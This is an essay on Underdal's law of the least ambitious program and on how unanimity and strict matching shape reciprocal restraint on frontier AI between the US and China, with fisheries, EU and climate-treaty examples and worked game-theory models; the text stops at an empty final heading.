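# The Law of the Least Ambitious Program and Reciprocal Restraint on Frontier AI

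## What the law says and where it came from

In 1980, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal formulated the law of the least ambitious program to describe international negotiations. He argued that where all the significant parties have to agree, joint action goes no further than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. Suppose that the United States and China each promise to restrain frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, but only as far as the other does. Applied to this case, the law would mean that the more reluctant government sets the level of restraint for both.

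Similar ideas appear in the phrase "the lowest common denominator" and in a remark by the German general Klaus Naumann, a former chairman of NATO's military committee, that the slowest ship sets the pace of the convoy. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), treat both as relatives of Underdal's law. The convoy is the better image because its ships have to stay together, and the law depends on the same condition.

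A reciprocal commitment is a promise to act that holds only if a named other party acts too. Two bakers on the same street make one when each agrees to close on Sundays if the other does. In strict matching, each closes for exactly as many hours as the other. Restraint on frontier AI could work the same way, with reciprocal limits on the pace, scale or use of the most capable systems.

The laggard is the party that prefers the weakest commitment on the issue being negotiated, and the highest level it will accept is the floor. Suppose two neighbors plan to split the cost of a fence equally. One would pay up to $1,000 and the other up to $300, so the floor is $300 each and the fence can cost at most $600. In symbols, let *a*ᵢ be the highest commitment that party *i* would accept rather than go without an agreement. A uniform commitment *x* among *n* parties must then satisfy *x* ≤ min(*a*₁,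 …, *a*ₙ). If one government would accept a delay of up to six months before releasing a new frontier system and the other would accept up to two, a uniform delay can be at most two months.

The word "floor" can mislead, because the lowest of the parties' limits is a ceiling on the agreement. This limit is the most the laggard will accept, not the outcome the laggard likes best. The reluctant neighbor might prefer a $100 share but still pay $300 rather than have no fence.

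### Herring in the North Sea

Underdal set out the law in *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), a study of the north-east Atlantic. Until 1977, most fishery limits there extended no more than 12 miles from the coast, and the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), an international body, was responsible for limiting catches beyond them. Its members could set catch limits and national quotas at their annual meeting, but under the objection procedure, any member that formally objected in time was exempt from a decision. Holden, a European Commission fisheries official, reports in *The Procedures Followed and the Problems Met by the European Economic Community* that agreed limits often never took effect for this reason, and that NEAFC had no means of acting against a member that overfished its quota. A limit therefore needed the consent of the states doing the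 fishing, whatever the formal voting rule.

Simmonds (2007) describes what followed for North Sea herring in *Comparison of two periods of North Sea herring stock management*. In 1967 some countries rejected advice to close the fishery for a month at a time, and delegates would not accept any measure without "equality of sacrifices", which was in effect a matching condition. In 1970 scientists suggested a limit of 500,000 tonnes, but NEAFC did not yet have the constitutional power to impose one, and the fleets caught 563,000. A proposal for quotas won a majority in 1973, but not the larger majority it needed to pass.

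In 1974 the members finally agreed on a limit of 494,000 tonnes for the following year, in line with the catches of earlier years. The fleets landed 275,000 tonnes in 1974 and 313,000 in 1975, so the limit did not restrain them. Norway had objected because it expected the limit to have no regulatory effect, but it withdrew the objection so that there could be an agreement. Simmonds concludes that, in practice, the members would agree to a limit only if it did not restrict their catches.

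By the end of 1975 the spawning stock was less than a tenth of its 1950s level. Scientists advised NEAFC to allow no directed herring fishing in 1976, according to the Secretary of State for Scotland in Hansard (1975), the British parliamentary record. NEAFC set a catch limit of 160,000 tonnes for the year. Lord Strabolgi, answering for the government in Hansard (1976), put the safe catch at about 110,000 tonnes and said that Britain's partners had refused to stop direct fishing in the second half of the year. Even the 160,000-tonne limit was still open to objection. The fishery closed in 1977, apart from small allowances for herring caught by accident, and stayed closed until 1983.

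This fits the law well but is weak evidence for it, because Underdal derived the law from the same fisheries. The fishing states' reluctance was also only one of the causes. Simmonds points to poor science, which gave delegates a reason to wait for the results of tagging experiments, and to NEAFC's early lack of authority.

By 1995 the stock was in much the same condition as in 1970. This time the scientists warned explicitly, and the two parties that now managed the stock, the European Union and Norway, cut the catch from 534,000 tonnes in 1995 to 275,000 in 1996. The stock recovered by 2003 without a closure. Two parties can therefore agree on a painful restriction even when each has a veto. This is compatible with the law, which limits an agreement to what the least enthusiastic party will accept, because what that party will accept can change.

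Meanwhile, states had changed whose agreement was needed to regulate fishing. On January 1, 1977 the members of the European Economic Community extended their fishery limits to 200 miles, and they then left NEAFC. In *The New Law of the Sea and Ocean Management*, a conference paper written after the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, Underdal expected such zones to relieve the deadlock, since one coastal state could now pass rules that had previously needed the consent of every significant fishing state. Where states still had to negotiate, Underdal thought that having fewer participants would often make agreement easier, and that the greater scope for package deals between two or a few states in a stable relationship might also help. Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, names the number of players and the conflict between their preferences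 as the two variables at the core of the 1980 study. Negotiations between Washington and Beijing would involve the smallest possible number of players, but their preferences could still conflict.

### The wording and its three assumptions

The 1980 statement, which Hovi and Sprinz reproduce, applies when international management is possible "only through agreement among all significant parties involved" and the parties consider the regulation "only on its own merits". Under these conditions, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

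The phrase about merits rules out trades across subjects. If Beijing accepted a limit on training runs in exchange for looser American export controls on chips, it would not be judging the limit on its merits, and the simple form of the law would no longer apply.

In a later paper, Underdal adds that the fate of a measure depends on the party least enthusiastic about *that particular* measure, which may be a different state each time. If one state blocks a closed season and another blocks a quota, the talks produce no regulation even though every state wants some. Underdal calls this a "rotating veto."

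Underdal derived the law from three assumptions. One is that decisions need unanimous consent. The decision rule is the share of parties that must agree to adopt a measure; a single juror can prevent a verdict if the jury has to be unanimous, but not if ten votes out of twelve are enough. Underdal assumed unanimity because most international decisions are negotiated agreements. Figures that Hovi and Sprinz take from a database of environmental regimes broadly support this assumption. Unanimity or consensus made up 47 percent of the formal decision rules and 79 percent of the rules in actual use, so governments seek general consent even where their treaties do not require it.

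The UN climate talks are the best-known current case. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, notes that the parties decide only by consensus, without a majority vote even as a last resort. Petri and Karlas (2025), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*, judge a move to majority voting highly unlikely because the consensus requirement hinders any major reform. Between two states, both must agree under either rule, since a majority of two is two.

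The next assumption is that states act purposively, choosing positions by weighing the expected consequences of their options. One option is always the fallback, which is what happens without an agreement. If a landlord and a tenant fail to agree on a new lease, the old one may continue, or the tenant may move out. Underdal's law assumes the second kind of fallback, in which each state decides for itself. A first US–China agreement to limit frontier AI would have that fallback. If an existing agreement would continue instead, requiring unanimity can protect the more ambitious side.

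Underdal also assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff, and neither enjoys nor resents what others gain. Such a state can still respond to what others do. A government that slows its AI developers because a rival's slowdown makes it feel safer is still pursuing its own payoff. The assumption fails only if a government would give up some of its own security or wealth to keep the other from gaining, which is quite possible between rivals. According to Hovi and Sprinz, Underdal offered all of these assumptions as helpful simplifications.

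### How a reluctant party moves

Even in 1980, Underdal thought that arguments, side-payments (compensation for agreeing to something unwelcome) and political pressure could shift the laggard's position. But the default favors opponents of new action, because supporters carry the burden of proof and most opponents hold a veto.

Underdal wrote in more detail about these means in a chapter for Zartman's *International Multilateral Negotiation* (1994). Under the heading of coercion the chapter covers rewards as well as punishments, and gives a simple measure of leverage. The power of state A to move state B on an issue *i* is

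*U*ᵢᴮ × *K*ᵢᴬ,

where *U*ᵢᴮ is B's interest in the issue and *K*ᵢᴬ is A's share of control over it. If either is zero, A has no leverage. The two instruments also differ in when they cost something: a promise is expensive if it works, because A then has to pay, and a threat is expensive if it fails, because A then has to carry it out.

A state can try to persuade others to cooperate by going first. In Underdal's example, a verified cut in one state's weapons may convince another that its offer of arms control is sincere. This helps most where both sides would prefer to cooperate but each fears being the only one to do so. Underdal also warns that if the first mover's sacrifice benefits the others, they may decide that they now need to do less themselves. A government that restrained its AI developers first might convince others that it was sincere, but it might also lead them to do less.

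### Who holds a veto

Underdal later refined the law to account for agreements that can go ahead without the least willing party. In the introduction to *The Politics of International Environmental Management* (1998), as Hovi and Sprinz report, he restricted the de facto veto to pivotal parties, those without which the agreement cannot be made or would not work. A state that merely refuses to join may be unable to stop the rest. Size alone does not make a state pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force although the United States had repudiated it.

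Negotiators can try to make a pivotal party less indispensable. Underdal's 1994 chapter describes how the promoters of trade and European treaties in the 1980s did this by isolating their main opponents. Members of the European Community indicated that they might proceed without Britain, and according to one account Underdal cites, this threat of exclusion was a major reason Britain accepted majority voting on the internal market.

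If either the United States or China stays out of a bilateral pledge, only the other's national policy remains, so each of them is necessarily pivotal. In a wider treaty on frontier AI, whether any other state was pivotal would depend on whether the treaty could work without it.

### Two meanings of "ambitious"

Hovi and Sprinz point out that neither of Underdal's formulations defines "ambitious." A program might be ambitious because it departs a long way from the status quo, or because it involves more cooperation, through more parties, more issues, stricter rules or more authority for an international body.

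The two measures can give opposite rankings. Suppose Washington and Beijing had already agreed to test frontier systems before release. One proposal would add a cap on the size of training runs, and another would scrap the tests. The two proposals could be equally ambitious if ambition means distance from the status quo. If it means the amount of cooperation, the cap is the most ambitious option, followed by leaving things alone and then scrapping the tests. Hovi and Sprinz measure ambition by the amount of cooperation, and "ambitious" has that sense from here on.

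The measure has a practical weakness, which they acknowledge. The law needs programs that can be ranked from less to more cooperative, and real proposals often can't be. For example, a strict cap on training runs and a looser set of rules covering training, release and military use have no obvious order. One government might be the laggard on the cap and the other on military use, which would start a rotating veto.

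## When unanimity favors the laggard and when it does not

When proposals have a clear order, Underdal's law has a short proof. For example, three states, A, B and C, might be negotiating how long AI developers must wait before releasing a new frontier system. A prefers a wait of 12 months, B prefers 6 and C prefers 2. There is no agreement yet, so the status quo is 0. If each state judges proposals only by their distance from its preferred wait, C dislikes a wait of 4 months exactly as much as no wait.

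A state whose preferred wait is *p* prefers a proposal *x* to the status quo *q* when |*x* − *p*| < |*q* − *p*|. If *q* is 0, this holds for every *x* between 0 and 2*p*. A would therefore accept up to 24 months, B up to 12 and C up to 4. Since all three must agree, no wait longer than 4 months can pass. C alone sets this limit, which would stay at 4 months even if A wanted a two-year wait.

The proof does not determine where between 0 and 4 months the agreement will fall. If C can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose its favorite, 2 months, and A and B will accept because they prefer that to no agreement. If A can make the offer, it will propose just under 4 months, and C will accept. Both outcomes fit Underdal's 1980 wording of the law, which is close to true by definition, since no state with a veto will agree to something it considers worse than no agreement. Hovi and Sprinz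 examine a stronger claim, that states adopt the least ambitious program proposed. Some of their exceptions count only against this claim.

### Moving the status quo

The proof also relied on a status quo of 0. With the same three favorites and a different starting point, unanimity has different effects.

| Wait already in force | Changes that all three would accept | What prevents more change |
|---|---|---|
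| 0 months | Any increase up to 4 months | C rejects a longer wait |
| 2 months | None | C rejects increases; A and B reject cuts |
| 6 months | None | B and C reject increases; A and B reject cuts |
| 12 months | None | All three reject increases; A rejects cuts |
| 15 months | Any cut down to 9 months | A rejects a shorter wait |

The 12-month wait already in force is the one A wants. B and C would both prefer a shorter wait, but A can veto the change. In three of Hovi and Sprinz's cases, one party wants no change. The status quo is the least ambitious program in one case, the middle one in another and the most ambitious in the third. It is the likely outcome in all three, so the least ambitious program prevails only when it is the status quo.

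The last row reverses the first. All three states now want a shorter wait, and A, which most favors restraint, limits how far they can cut it. Suppose each proposes the wait it prefers. A would rather keep 15 months than drop to 6 or 2, so it vetoes both. B and C then accept A's proposal of 12, because it is shorter than 15. Hovi and Sprinz describe a case with this structure, in which the most ambitious of three proposals is likely to win under unanimity.

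### When an agreement is already in force

A high status quo usually comes from an earlier agreement that continues if the parties fail to replace it. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council imposed economic sanctions on Iraq, which any of the five permanent members could have vetoed. Lifting the sanctions later required nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so any permanent member could also keep them in place. Hovi and Sprinz conclude that the supporters of sanctions now had the final say, where the skeptics had it before. Supporters can gain this advantage even without strict unanimity, as with existing trade bans under CITES, the treaty on endangered species.

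The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf had explained this shift in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), a study of West German federalism and the European Community. The trap arises when central decisions depend directly on the consent of member governments and that consent must be unanimous or nearly so. When governments first set up such a system, failure to agree means that each goes on acting separately. Those that see no gain in a common policy stay out or demand compensation. Once the system is running and members cannot realistically leave, failure to agree means that the existing policy continues. Even as circumstances change and the policy fits them less well, a single member that still prefers it can prevent its repeal.

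Scharpf's main European example is the Common Agricultural Policy. France wanted free access to the larger European market for its farmers, and West Germany wanted to keep its high food prices. The compromise created an open market with prices close to the German level and a common fund that bought what farmers could not sell. Surpluses grew, and by 1984 the policy cost 16.5 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency), or 65 percent of Community spending. West Germany, one of the two large net contributors, had badly underestimated the cost, as had everyone else. By the time it noticed, changing the policy required unanimous agreement.

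This protection depends on how hard it is to leave. Scharpf notes that Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both won significant changes by credibly threatening to leave the Community. Hovi and Sprinz add that leaving an environmental treaty may harm a state much less than leaving the European Union. Ease of exit matters more in a two-party agreement, because one departure ends it. If Washington and Beijing could each withdraw from an AI agreement at six months' notice, either could end it without the other's consent. The keener government's veto over repeal would then give it little protection unless something else deterred the other from withdrawing.

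### Britain and the European Court of Justice

Hovi and Sprinz's fullest example of unanimity protecting an ambitious status quo is a British attempt to curb the European Court of Justice. In a series of decisions, the Court had made it easier for individuals to enforce their Community rights in national courts, and governments could now owe them damages. At the 1996–97 conference on revising the European treaties, Britain proposed to limit this liability to grave and manifest breaches, to give governments more scope to apply national time limits to claims, and to state in the treaty that the Court could restrict the retrospective effect of its judgments.

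The British government presented this as a matter of cost. Lord Chesham said in a written answer that the proposals would make it less likely that judgments placed disproportionate costs on businesses and member states (Hansard, 1996). The government also had a broader complaint. In the House of Commons that July, a Conservative MP complained that the European institutions felt bound to pursue legal integration at the expense of national discretion. The minister, David Davis, called this the "federalist ratchet" and said the government was committed to stopping it (Hansard, 1996).

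Treaty changes needed every government's consent, so without agreement the Court would keep its existing powers. Those powers entailed more cooperation than any of the British proposals, so the least ambitious program was the one that required a change, and it failed. In November 1996 European Voice (1996), a newspaper covering the EU, reported that the British ideas had little support and that no other government had submitted detailed reforms of the Court. Hansard (1997) records that in December 1997 a minister in Britain's new government answered only "None" when an MP asked what it was doing to promote limits on retrospective compensation and national time limits.

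Hovi and Sprinz say the proposals failed because of the unanimity rule. That is probably too strong, because a campaign with so little support would most likely also have lost a majority vote. The rule did make the Court's position safer. Hovi and Sprinz name France and Germany as sympathetic to reform, but even if those two had won over most of the others, one small state could still have blocked it.

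In the same negotiations, unanimity also favored governments that were skeptical of the Court. Governments were discussing whether to bring visas, asylum and border controls into ordinary Community law. European Voice noted that this would give the Court a role in these fields for the first time, so the skeptics could preserve the status quo with a veto. The resulting Treaty of Amsterdam gave the Court a restricted role, in which only national courts of last instance could refer such cases to it.

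The failed British proposals show a limit of Underdal's law but do not refute it. Its 1980 wording applies to management that states can establish only by agreement, and the Court's powers were already established.

### The order of voting

In Hovi and Sprinz's last exception, no agreement is in force and both parties want one. Suppose A's ideal is a 12-month wait and B's is an 8-month wait, and each prefers the other's proposal to no agreement. They vote on one proposal, and if either party vetoes it, they vote on the other. If both proposals fail, there is no agreement.

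- **A's 12 months comes first.** B knows that if it vetoes 12, A will still prefer 8 to nothing. B therefore vetoes 12, and both accept 8.
- **B's 8 months comes first.** A knows that if it vetoes 8, B will still prefer 12 to nothing. A therefore vetoes 8, and both accept 12.

The last proposal wins, and in the second order that is the more ambitious one. This counts against the claim that unanimity always favors the least ambitious program. The outcome is still consistent with the floor, because B would accept anything up to 16 months.

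The order of proposals stops mattering once the keener state's proposal exceeds what the laggard will accept. If B's favorite were 4 months, it would accept no more than 8 and would veto 12 whether that proposal came first or second. A would know this and accept 4 months even if that were proposed first. Setting the agenda can therefore help the keener state only within the range the laggard would accept.

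The example also works only if the voting reliably ends. Two governments negotiating without a chair can always return to a proposal that one of them has rejected, so a veto cast in the hope of something better may only prolong the talks or end them. Hovi and Sprinz acknowledge that parties can fail to agree even when all of them prefer every proposal on the table to the status quo.

### Veto players and the joint-decision trap compared

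Underdal's law, Scharpf's trap and the theory of veto players lead to different predictions, though some scholars treat them as the same idea. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or group whose agreement is necessary to change policy. He developed the concept to compare national political systems, where presidents, legislative chambers and coalition parties can all be veto players.

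The theory's central quantity is the winset of the status quo, which is the set of policies that can defeat the status quo. In the opening example, the winset runs from 0 to 4 months. A large winset makes change more likely and allows bigger changes. Adding a veto player, or moving two veto players further apart along a line, can shrink the winset but never enlarge it. Divisions inside a veto player make change easier, because a group that decides by majority may accept some changes that a single leader at its center would refuse.

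Tsebelis's theory estimates how much policy can change, but not whether the change will be toward more cooperation or less. Underdal's law does give a direction, because it assumes that the parties start with no cooperation. In Scharpf's trap, a common policy that once suited everyone can get steadily worse while the rules for changing it stay the same. Scharpf also warns that members may have given up the power to deal with a problem separately, so a deadlock leaves them with no good policy, either jointly or individually.

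European environmental policy grew in the 1980s under the unanimity rule, which counts against Scharpf's pessimism. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of a directive on pollution from power plants and other large combustion plants, on which Britain was the laggard. Other members compensated the states that had sided with Britain, and the British government, now isolated, made concessions. Compensation can thus change a third state's position even if the laggard's interests stay the same. A bilateral negotiation has no third states to win over, so the more ambitious government would have to change the laggard's position directly.

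Tsebelis's diagrams have two policy dimensions, which allows states to trade concessions across issues. Suppose states A and B are negotiating two waits, one before the public release of a frontier system and one before its military use. A prefers 10 months for release and 2 for military use, and B prefers 2 and 10. If they settle each issue separately, the state that wants only 2 months will accept at most 4, so the best they can do is 4 months on each. Both would prefer 6 months on each, which is about 5.7 units from each state's favorite combination, compared with 6.3 for 4 months on each. Underdal's law leaves such trades out, but this one works because each state is the laggard on a different issue. If the same state were the laggard on both, a package would have to include something else that it wanted.

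An agreement between two governments can also have more than two veto players. A US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so just over a third of the senators could block a pledge that both presidents supported. By Tsebelis's reasoning, each domestic body with a veto can only narrow the range of possible agreements or leave it unchanged.

### Marching at the pace of the slowest

*Marching at the Pace of the Slowest* (Ward, Grundig and Zorick 2001) models climate negotiations as a contest between leaders for the support of veto players. Leaders, such as the European Union and the United States, make proposals and try to influence the veto players. The veto players, who include other countries and domestic lobbies, then accept or reject the proposals. Ward and colleagues use the model to explain why climate policy had changed so little, which veto players attract the most attention,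 and why leaders who want less progress have such a strong bargaining position.

Hovi and Sprinz note that the underlying logic differs somewhat from that of Underdal's law, although the title sounds like a restatement of it. In Underdal's account, the laggard has power because it can refuse. In the model of Ward and colleagues, an actor who wants little progress can also be a leader, making proposals and trying to influence others. Such a leader has an easier task whenever the status quo is weak, because blocking a stronger policy takes only one refusal, while adopting it requires winning over every veto player.

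A reluctant government could use the same advantage in talks on frontier AI. If Washington were the more reluctant side, for example, it might not have to reject a Chinese proposal openly, because opposition in the Senate could be enough to defeat it. The model is therefore a reason to look at whom a government is lobbying as well as at its official position. Under the model, a keen government may also have to spend much of its effort on opponents of a deal in the other country, over whom it is likely to have little influence.

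### What the models imply for a first agreement

Models like these show what follows from a given set of preferences and rules, but they cannot show what the preferences are. The 12, 6 and 2 months in the opening example are invented, and the model cannot supply the equivalent figures for Washington or Beijing. Governments also have reason to hide these figures, since a state that admits it would accept 4 months is unlikely to secure a deal for 2. *Veto Players* (2013), a chapter in the textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, notes that predicting a particular outcome also requires knowing the sequence of decisions and which player sets the agenda. Two governments that have no standing procedure for negotiating AI limits would first have to agree on one.

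The proofs in this section also treat each state's favorite as fixed, although a promise of matching restraint may change how much restraint a state wants. They leave out cheating too, but a state that doubts the other will keep its word may reject a limit that it would accept if it could verify compliance.

With those reservations, the models imply fairly clearly that unanimity would favor the laggard in a first agreement. If talks failed, each government would decide for itself, so the keener government would have no existing limit to defend with its veto, and a uniform limit could not go above the floor. The keener government could try to trade across issues, pay for concessions or control the agenda, though agenda control would help only below the floor.

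Once an agreement was in force and hard to leave, the keener government could use the same veto to block repeal of the limit. This gives it a reason to accept a weak first agreement, but it also gives the laggard a reason to be more cautious at the start, as Britain was about the "federalist ratchet," and to ask for an expiry date or an easy exit. An expiry date would largely restore the original situation, because the limit would lapse unless both governments agreed to renew it.

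Even a permanent agreement could lose its effect. Suppose the two governments capped the computing power a developer may use to train a system. As training methods improved, developers could build more capable systems under the same cap. The keener government would then want to lower the cap, but the laggard could refuse.

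## How a matching condition changes what the laggard will accept

In the examples so far, each state wanted a fixed wait, whatever the others did. A promise of matching restraint can change how long a state is willing to wait. A farmer who would spend $100 alone on draining a shared meadow might spend $200 if the neighbor had to spend $200 too, because each dollar the farmer spent would then bring two dollars' worth of drainage. Likewise, a laggard may accept more restraint if its rival has to match it than it would choose alone.

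A pledge of strict matching depends on the higher level of restraint. It can still reduce restraint overall, because the more willing state may have to lower its restraint to the level the laggard prefers.

### A worked example

Suppose that states A and B each delay their new frontier systems by some number of months. A month of delay by either state benefits both, perhaps because it leaves more time to find dangerous faults. State *i* values each month at *b*ᵢ. Its own delay of *q*ᵢ months costs it *q*ᵢ²/2, so every extra month costs more than the last. Its payoff is

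*b*ᵢ × (total restraint) − *q*ᵢ²/2.

A state acting alone extends its delay until it loses as much from one more month as it gains, which happens at *q* = *b*. Under strict matching, the other state delays a month for every month that the first state does. The first state's payoff becomes 2*bq* − *q*²/2, which is highest at *q* = 2*b*, so each state wants to delay twice as long as it would alone.

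Let A's *b* be 3 and B's be lower, and suppose for now that a matched agreement settles at the level B likes best.

| B's *b* | Total restraint, each acting alone | Total restraint, matched | B's payoff, each acting alone | B's payoff, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.625 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 5.625 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 10.625 | 12.5 |

When B's *b* is 2.5, matching nearly doubles total restraint, from 5.5 months to 10. When *b* is 0.5, matching cuts the total from 3.5 months to 2, because B's restraint rises only from half a month to one month while A's falls from three months to one.

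Which case applies depends on B's value, *b*. The total is 3 + *b* if each acts alone and 4*b* if they match, so matching raises the total only if *b* is above 1. B's own payoff is 3*b* + *b*²/2 if each acts alone and 2*b*² if they match, so B accepts matching only if *b* is at least 2. If *b* is between 1 and 2, matching would increase total restraint, but B would refuse because it already gets three months from A without doing anything in return. No other matched level would change its mind, because 2*b* is the one it prefers most.

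A laggard with a lower *b* will agree only if A would otherwise do less. B accepts its favorite matched level only if A would restrain for no more than 1.5*b* months without a deal, which is three-quarters of a month when *b* is 0.5. A could threaten to stop restraining unless B matched it, but A wants three months for its own sake. If B refused and A carried out the threat, A's payoff would fall from 6 to 1.5. If B gave in and both delayed by a month, A would still get only 5.5. A would gain from the threat only if it could push B past its favorite level, to more than about 1.1 months each. B would accept up to about 1.9 months each if it believed that A would otherwise do nothing.

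The laggard will also accept levels above or below its favorite. When B's *b* is 2.5, B likes a matched delay of five months best but would accept any from about 3.1 to 6.9 months. A's favorite of six months is in that range, so A would get it if it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Even a government that sincerely favors restraint may also welcome a matching pledge that leads to less of it. If B's *b* were 0.8, matching at B's favorite would reduce the total from 3.8 months to 3.2, yet A's payoff would rise from 6.9 to about 8.3, because A would no longer undertake its last months of restraint, which are the most burdensome.

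### Exact matches, minimums and additions

A pledge could instead set a minimum that either state may exceed. Such a pledge could not lower A's restraint, so A could still delay for three months when B's *b* is 0.5. But B would gain nothing by raising its delay from half a month to one, since A would delay for three in any case. A minimum gives the laggard a reason to delay longer only if it makes the keener state delay longer than it would have alone.

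Another possibility is to match only what each side adds. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (Molina, Akçay and colleagues, 2020) models two unequal countries that first announce how much they will cut for each unit the other cuts, and then choose how much to cut unconditionally. Both count cuts from the emissions they would have had without an agreement. In equilibrium, both emit less and are better off than when they act alone, however unequal they are. The matching rates are reciprocals, so if one country cuts half a ton for each ton the other cuts, the other cuts two tons for each ton the first cuts.

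In the worked example with B's *b* at 0.5, these conditions require B to add about 0.55 months for each month that A adds. A goes from 3 months to about 4.65, and B from 0.5 to about 1.4. The total rises from 3.5 to about 6.1, and both states gain. B would reject an equal match but accepts this one, because it keeps the benefit of the 3 months A would have done anyway and bargains only over the months A adds.

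The scheme has two demanding requirements. Both countries must keep their promises. If they can break them, Molina and colleagues find that the only equilibrium is the one without an agreement. Both countries must also know what each would have done alone. A government negotiating over AI could count its existing policy as a concession by claiming that it had planned no restraint, and the other side would struggle to disprove the claim.

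*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) likewise proposes replacing unconditional climate pledges with binding ones that depend on each other. But voters may not respond as the models assume. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries, in which only unconditional pledges by a government increased public support for ambitious policy in other countries. These experiments measured public opinion on climate, and governments may judge a rival's offer on AI more dispassionately. The results still count against assuming that a conditional offer makes a reluctant country more willing to act.

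### If neither would restrain alone

In the example, A would delay by three months whatever B did. But in a race, A might fear that B would use those months to get ahead. Suppose that for each month by which a state's delay exceeds its rival's, the state loses an extra 3 and the rival gains 3. A month of unilateral delay is worth 3 to A but brings an extra loss of 3, so A does nothing. B values restraint less, so it does nothing either.

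Under strict matching neither state falls behind, and each again wants to delay by 2*b* months. With B's *b* at 0.5, both delay by one month. Total restraint rises from 0 to 2 months, B's payoff from 0 to 0.5, and A's from 0 to 5.5. All of this restraint comes from the same pledge that cut the total from 3.5 months to 2 in the original example. The threshold of 1 also disappears, because any matched restraint is more than none.

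The effect of strict matching on frontier AI depends largely on what the keener government would do without a deal. If it would restrain its developers anyway, strict matching with a very reluctant rival could give it a reason to loosen those restraints. If it would not, a weak matched pledge is better than no pledge, provided that both sides keep it.

That condition is harder to meet in a race, because the fear of falling behind makes cheating more tempting even though it also makes a matched pledge more useful. If A kept its promise of one month and B secretly broke its own, B's payoff would be 3.5, seven times what it gets from complying, and A's would be −0.5.

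### When a state minds the other's gain

Fear of losing a race is compatible with Underdal's assumption that states care only about their own payoffs. Powell (1991) makes a related argument in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. His model explains states' concern for relative gains, meaning gains compared with a rival's, by the constraints they face rather than by a basic difference in what they want.

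The assumption does fail if a state treats its rival's gain as a loss in itself. One way to represent this is to subtract a fraction *w* of the rival's payoff from the state's own. Under strict matching, B's favorite level then changes from 2*b*ᴮ to

2(*b*ᴮ − *w* × *b*ᴬ) / (1 − *w*).

With *b*ᴬ at 3, *b*ᴮ at 2.5 and *w* at one-half, B wants four months instead of five. When *w* is five-sixths, B wants none, although five matched months would raise both states' own payoffs. By contrast, A's favorite matched level rises from six months to seven when *w* is one-half, because equal restraint benefits A more than B. Concern for relative gains therefore reduces the restraint wanted by the laggard, whose consent limits the agreement.

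The floor still limits the agreement, but an observer could no longer predict B's position from B's own costs and benefits alone. Showing B that it would gain from a deal might not persuade it. A side-payment to B would be more likely to, since it raises B's payoff and lowers A's.

Relative concerns also weaken unilateral restraint. When *w* is one-half, the two states acting alone would delay by 1.75 months and 1 month, a total of 2.75 months. Matching at B's preferred level would still raise the total to 8 months. The problem is most severe between two rivals, because each has only the other to compare itself with. In a larger group, a state that gains a little less than one partner may still gain relative to everyone else.

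### Negotiating a single number

In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (2014), the economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known case for building matching into a treaty. He argued that climate negotiators should agree on one minimum carbon price for all countries instead of bargaining over a separate emissions limit for each. Each country would collect the price at home and keep the revenue.

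A country that negotiates its own emissions limit wants it as loose as possible, since a tight limit is costly and mostly benefits others. Under a uniform price, the same country has a reason to want a higher price, because although it would pay more, every other country would also have to cut emissions. Weitzman calls this a "countervailing force" against free-riding.

*On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman 2017) derives the general result that a country's favorite price equals the damage it suffers from one more ton of emissions, multiplied by the number of tons the whole world cuts for each ton the country itself cuts. In a simplified version in Weitzman's 2015 lecture slides, everyone's emissions respond equally to the price, so the multiplier is the number of parties. With two parties it is two, which gives the *q* = 2*b* of the worked example.

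Matching gives each government in two-party talks less reason to make a strong agreement than it would have in a larger group. Ten states bound by one level would each want ten times what they would do alone, while two states would each want only twice as much. Two governments may still find it easier to reach an agreement. Weitzman quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot, and Underdal also expected small numbers to help.

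The multiplier also depends on how the rule affects each side. If a cap on training runs made A give up three months of progress for every month that B gave up, B would want 4*b* instead of 2*b*. The same rule can therefore restrain the two sides unequally. A laggard will be keener on a rule that restrains its rival more, and the rival will probably notice the imbalance too.

Weitzman's proposal would use majority voting to keep the laggard from setting the price. Countries' votes would be weighted by population, so the result would follow the median voter. Weitzman wrote that significant progress seems "virtually impossible" under the consensus rule of the UN climate talks. Majority voting cannot help two states that each hold a veto. In the worked example, the matched level that maximizes their combined payoff is *b*ᴬ + *b*ᴮ. When B's *b* is 2.5, that level is 5.5 months, close to the 5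 that B prefers. When B's *b* is 0.5, the best level is 3.5 months, but B prefers 1. Matching thus works well when the laggard is nearly as keen as its partner, but much less well when the two are far apart.

It can, however, reduce the incentive to bluff. Under a smallest-common-denominator rule, each party proposes a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal binds everyone. *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) shows why each participant should propose the level it wants everyone to adopt, a prediction that the paper's experiments broadly supported. Suppose B wants five months. If it proposes four, it gets four, and if it proposes six and A does too, it gets six. B likes both outcomes less than five. The rule cannot push B beyond five, but B no longer gains by pretending to want less than it does.

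Weitzman asks in the lecture slides whether countries would need serious side-payments to accept a uniform price, and whether needing them would spoil the argument. *Internalizing the Climate Externality* adds that a binding price would need a serious compliance mechanism and suggests tariffs on countries that do not comply. For frontier AI, negotiators would also have to find the single number to negotiate over. A delay in months is simple, but a short delay to a very capable system might matter more than a long delay to a weaker one.

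### Starting with the keen states

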